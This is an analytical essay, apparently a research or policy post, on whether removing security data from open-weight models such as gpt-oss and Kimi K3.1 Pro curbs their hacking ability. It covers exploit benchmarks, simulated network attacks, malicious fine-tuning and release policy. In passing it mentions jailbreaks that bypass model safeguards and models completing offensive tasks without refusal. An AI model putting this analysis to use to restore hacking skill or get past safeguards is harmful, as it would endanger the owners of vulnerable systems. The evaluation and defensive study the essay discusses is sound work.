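The researchers say they may have underestimated a determined attacker in several ways. Their training sets were small and included no undisclosed flaws in real software. Their agents used only basic tools, although other researchers had found that systems that divide work among several agents are better at hacking. They also assumed that risk depends only on test scores, but a model that is cheaper or easier to fine-tune might attract more misuse.

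The comparison with other open-weight models errs in the opposite direction, making gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The researchers didn't maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so those models' worst cases are higher than their reported scores. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little.

Using o3 for comparison is more debatable. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 wasn't its most capable system. A score near o3's shows that gpt-oss was probably below OpenAI's High threshold, but not how far below. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the work an attacker would need to do.

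Later open-weight models have passed gpt-oss in hacking, though not at first on every test. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by 50.5 to 42.2 on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications, but trailed it by 40.0 to 49.5 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The models of 2026 are much better at hacking than both. Gpt-oss failed on small simulated networks even after hacking-specific training, whereas Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a larger network without the testers training it for hacking.

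### Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release but kept the general coding tasks.

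It then tested each model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's built-in protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin reports two other models' scores on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
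| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of failures, from 9.5% to 19%, but this undid only about a sixth of the 57.2-point improvement over Kimi K3.

An attacker can make up for much of the difference with a few more tries, and can easily check whether each exploit works. If all tasks were equally hard and all tries independent, a score of 81% in three tries would mean a 42.5% chance of success per try. The released model would then score 89% with four tries and 94% with five, which is above the unfiltered version's score with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the hardest would take more tries, and the attacker might never succeed at some.

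The removal also came late, after Kimi K3's pretraining, so K3.1 Pro presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned then about security. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was much less effective when it started partway through training. Moonshot's comparison shows the effect of stopping security training partway through, so a model that had never trained on security material might have scored lower.

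The two K3.1 Pro scores don't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning would restore. To measure that, someone would have to train the released model on security tasks and repeat the test. An attacker could easily find public material on software flaws to train it on. OpenAI's hacking-specific training barely improved gpt-oss, which suggests that such training doesn't always help, but Moonshot's comparison shows that security data raised K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points. Even if fine-tuning restored all of those points, the attacker would gain much less than the model already offers without it.

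### What outside testers found

The British and American government institutes for AI testing evaluated the earlier Kimi K3 in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running its own code, which the best closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

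Kimi K3's scores of 32% on ExploitBench and 33.3% on Moonshot's test measure different things. Moonshot counted only tasks where the model ran its own code, and by that standard Kimi K3 scored zero on ExploitBench. V8 is probably a harder target than the average program in Moonshot's test, and the conditions also differed. The released K3.1 Pro's score of 81% is therefore not its chance of breaking into any given piece of software.

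The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the averages understate the gap. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted an attack route in it.

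Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Kimi refused none of the tasks, although it had refused almost every direct harmful request in the tests for *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

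AISI tested the version from which Moonshot had removed the security data. No outside score exists for the unfiltered version, so the result can't confirm the 9.5-point reduction. But it does show that after the removal, the model could still attack defended networks about as well as the best closed models could five months before Moonshot released the weights.

### Two halves of a better test

Testing whether data removal protects an open-weight model requires four measurements: one version trained with the data and one trained without it, each measured before and after an attacker's fine-tuning. Moonshot compared the two versions before fine-tuning. OpenAI measured the filtered model before and after fine-tuning, but had only an imperfect stand-in for an unfiltered version. Deep Ignorance, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports all four measurements, but on much smaller models.

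Pretraining a large model twice would make the full set expensive. Moonshot avoided this by removing data only from later training, where a second version costs less. A developer could do the same and then fine-tune both versions, as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, for a small fraction of the cost of a new model.

Such tests were rare in 2025, and new models keep arriving. Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, which it built for software engineering and office work, on December 1. In Amazon's tests, Ergo scored 74.2% on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, against 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65.4% on Amazon's own engineering tasks, against Kimi's 58.6%. Ergo is a strong programmer by these benchmarks, but they don't measure how well it could hack after an attacker had fine-tuned it for that purpose. Knowing this matters more for a strong programming model if hacking ability comes largely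 from general programming skill.

### Why a skill may be harder to remove than a fact

Filtering can keep specialised facts out of a model because few documents contain them. Hacking relies more on skills that a model learns from harmless work, such as fixing ordinary bugs. To exploit a flaw or fix a bug, the model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what went wrong, write a test program, interpret the error and try again.

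An invented example shows how much such general abilities could matter. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 0.8^5, or 33%, of exploits. If better general training raises the figure to 96% per step, the model completes 82%. This roughly reproduces the gap between Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro without assuming any added training on security.

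The results for gpt-oss fit this explanation. Web access improved its biology scores, which suggests that they had been limited partly by missing facts it could look up. In the hacking challenges, it didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Its mistakes there were mostly poor programming or project management, and training on hacking challenges hardly reduced them.

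It is still an inference that a skill is harder to remove than a body of facts, because neither company ran an experiment that separates the two. Moonshot may have missed some security material in its later training data, and Kimi K3's pretraining may have supplied the rest. Kimi K3, the earlier model, did well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits, which shows that general coding ability doesn't automatically make a model good at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on answers from Anthropic's Claude about general knowledge, programming and work as an agent. If so, training specific to security matters more than the five-step calculation implies.

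Narrow skills can also be removed from at least some small models. Lee and colleagues kept multiplication and division out of a model that could still add and subtract, even though the four skills are closely related. A fairer comparison for hacking would pretrain two large models on the same ordinary code but leave all security material out of one model's training data from the start. Researchers could then fine-tune both and see whether the gap in hacking ability closes faster than it does for biology.

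Biology and computing each involve both facts and skills. In computing, for example, knowing that a certain version of a program has a certain flaw is knowledge of a fact, while in biology, finding out why an experiment failed is a skill. Even after fine-tuning with practice material made for the purpose, gpt-oss did worse than human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. As models get better at such reasoning, filtering biology documents may protect less than it did in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

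If the inference is right, a company that sells a coding assistant can remove hacking material from the training data with little effect on its customers, but most of the danger would come from the general programming ability they are paying for.

### Does staying behind closed models limit the harm?

Moonshot defends the release mainly by comparing K3.1 Pro with models that are already available. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot argues that attackers who can already use a better model gain little from this one, while organisations with old and rarely inspected software gain a tool for finding their own flaws. It also thinks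 such capability should spread gradually.

Outside measurements support the claim that open-weight models are behind closed ones. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about level with one released five months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a somewhat longer gap for GLM-5.3. Closed models have also improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, in every completed run, broke into a well-defended simulated network with no planted way in.

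However, the comparison leaves out the closed models' safeguards. AISI switched them off to measure the GPT models' full capabilities, which the public can't do. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheaply for Grok 4.5, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an attacker who can't get past a provider's safeguards, the most capable model available may be a slightly weaker one without working safeguards.

Copies of K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot can't update, can also become more useful to an attacker over time. Better agent software can divide an attack among several copies and check their work, newer models can write training examples for them, and cheaper chips allow more attempts. The December tests therefore show only what the model can do with the tools of December 2026. AISI has warned that capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted by The Decoder).

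Moonshot could argue that K3.1 Pro will add little to the risk because newer open-weight models will probably have overtaken it by the time those tools arrive. That may be true of any single release, but it depends on other developers continuing to publish stronger models. If each new model adds three points to the best open-weight score and every developer compares its model only with earlier ones, ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem when they defended the release of gpt-oss on similar grounds, and they recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

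In Moonshot's own table, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 4.7 points higher than K3.1 Pro on the exploit test, so by this measure K3.1 Pro was no more capable than what anyone could already download. But K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many of the tasks as the model Moonshot had released three months earlier.

The delay between closed and open models helps defenders who use it. The flaws in Moonshot's test were already public, and an organisation that installs the fixes within a few months is protected against exploits of those flaws. Many organisations take longer, and some equipment never gets updated. In those cases, a lead of four to seven months only postpones when an attacker can run a capable model in private.
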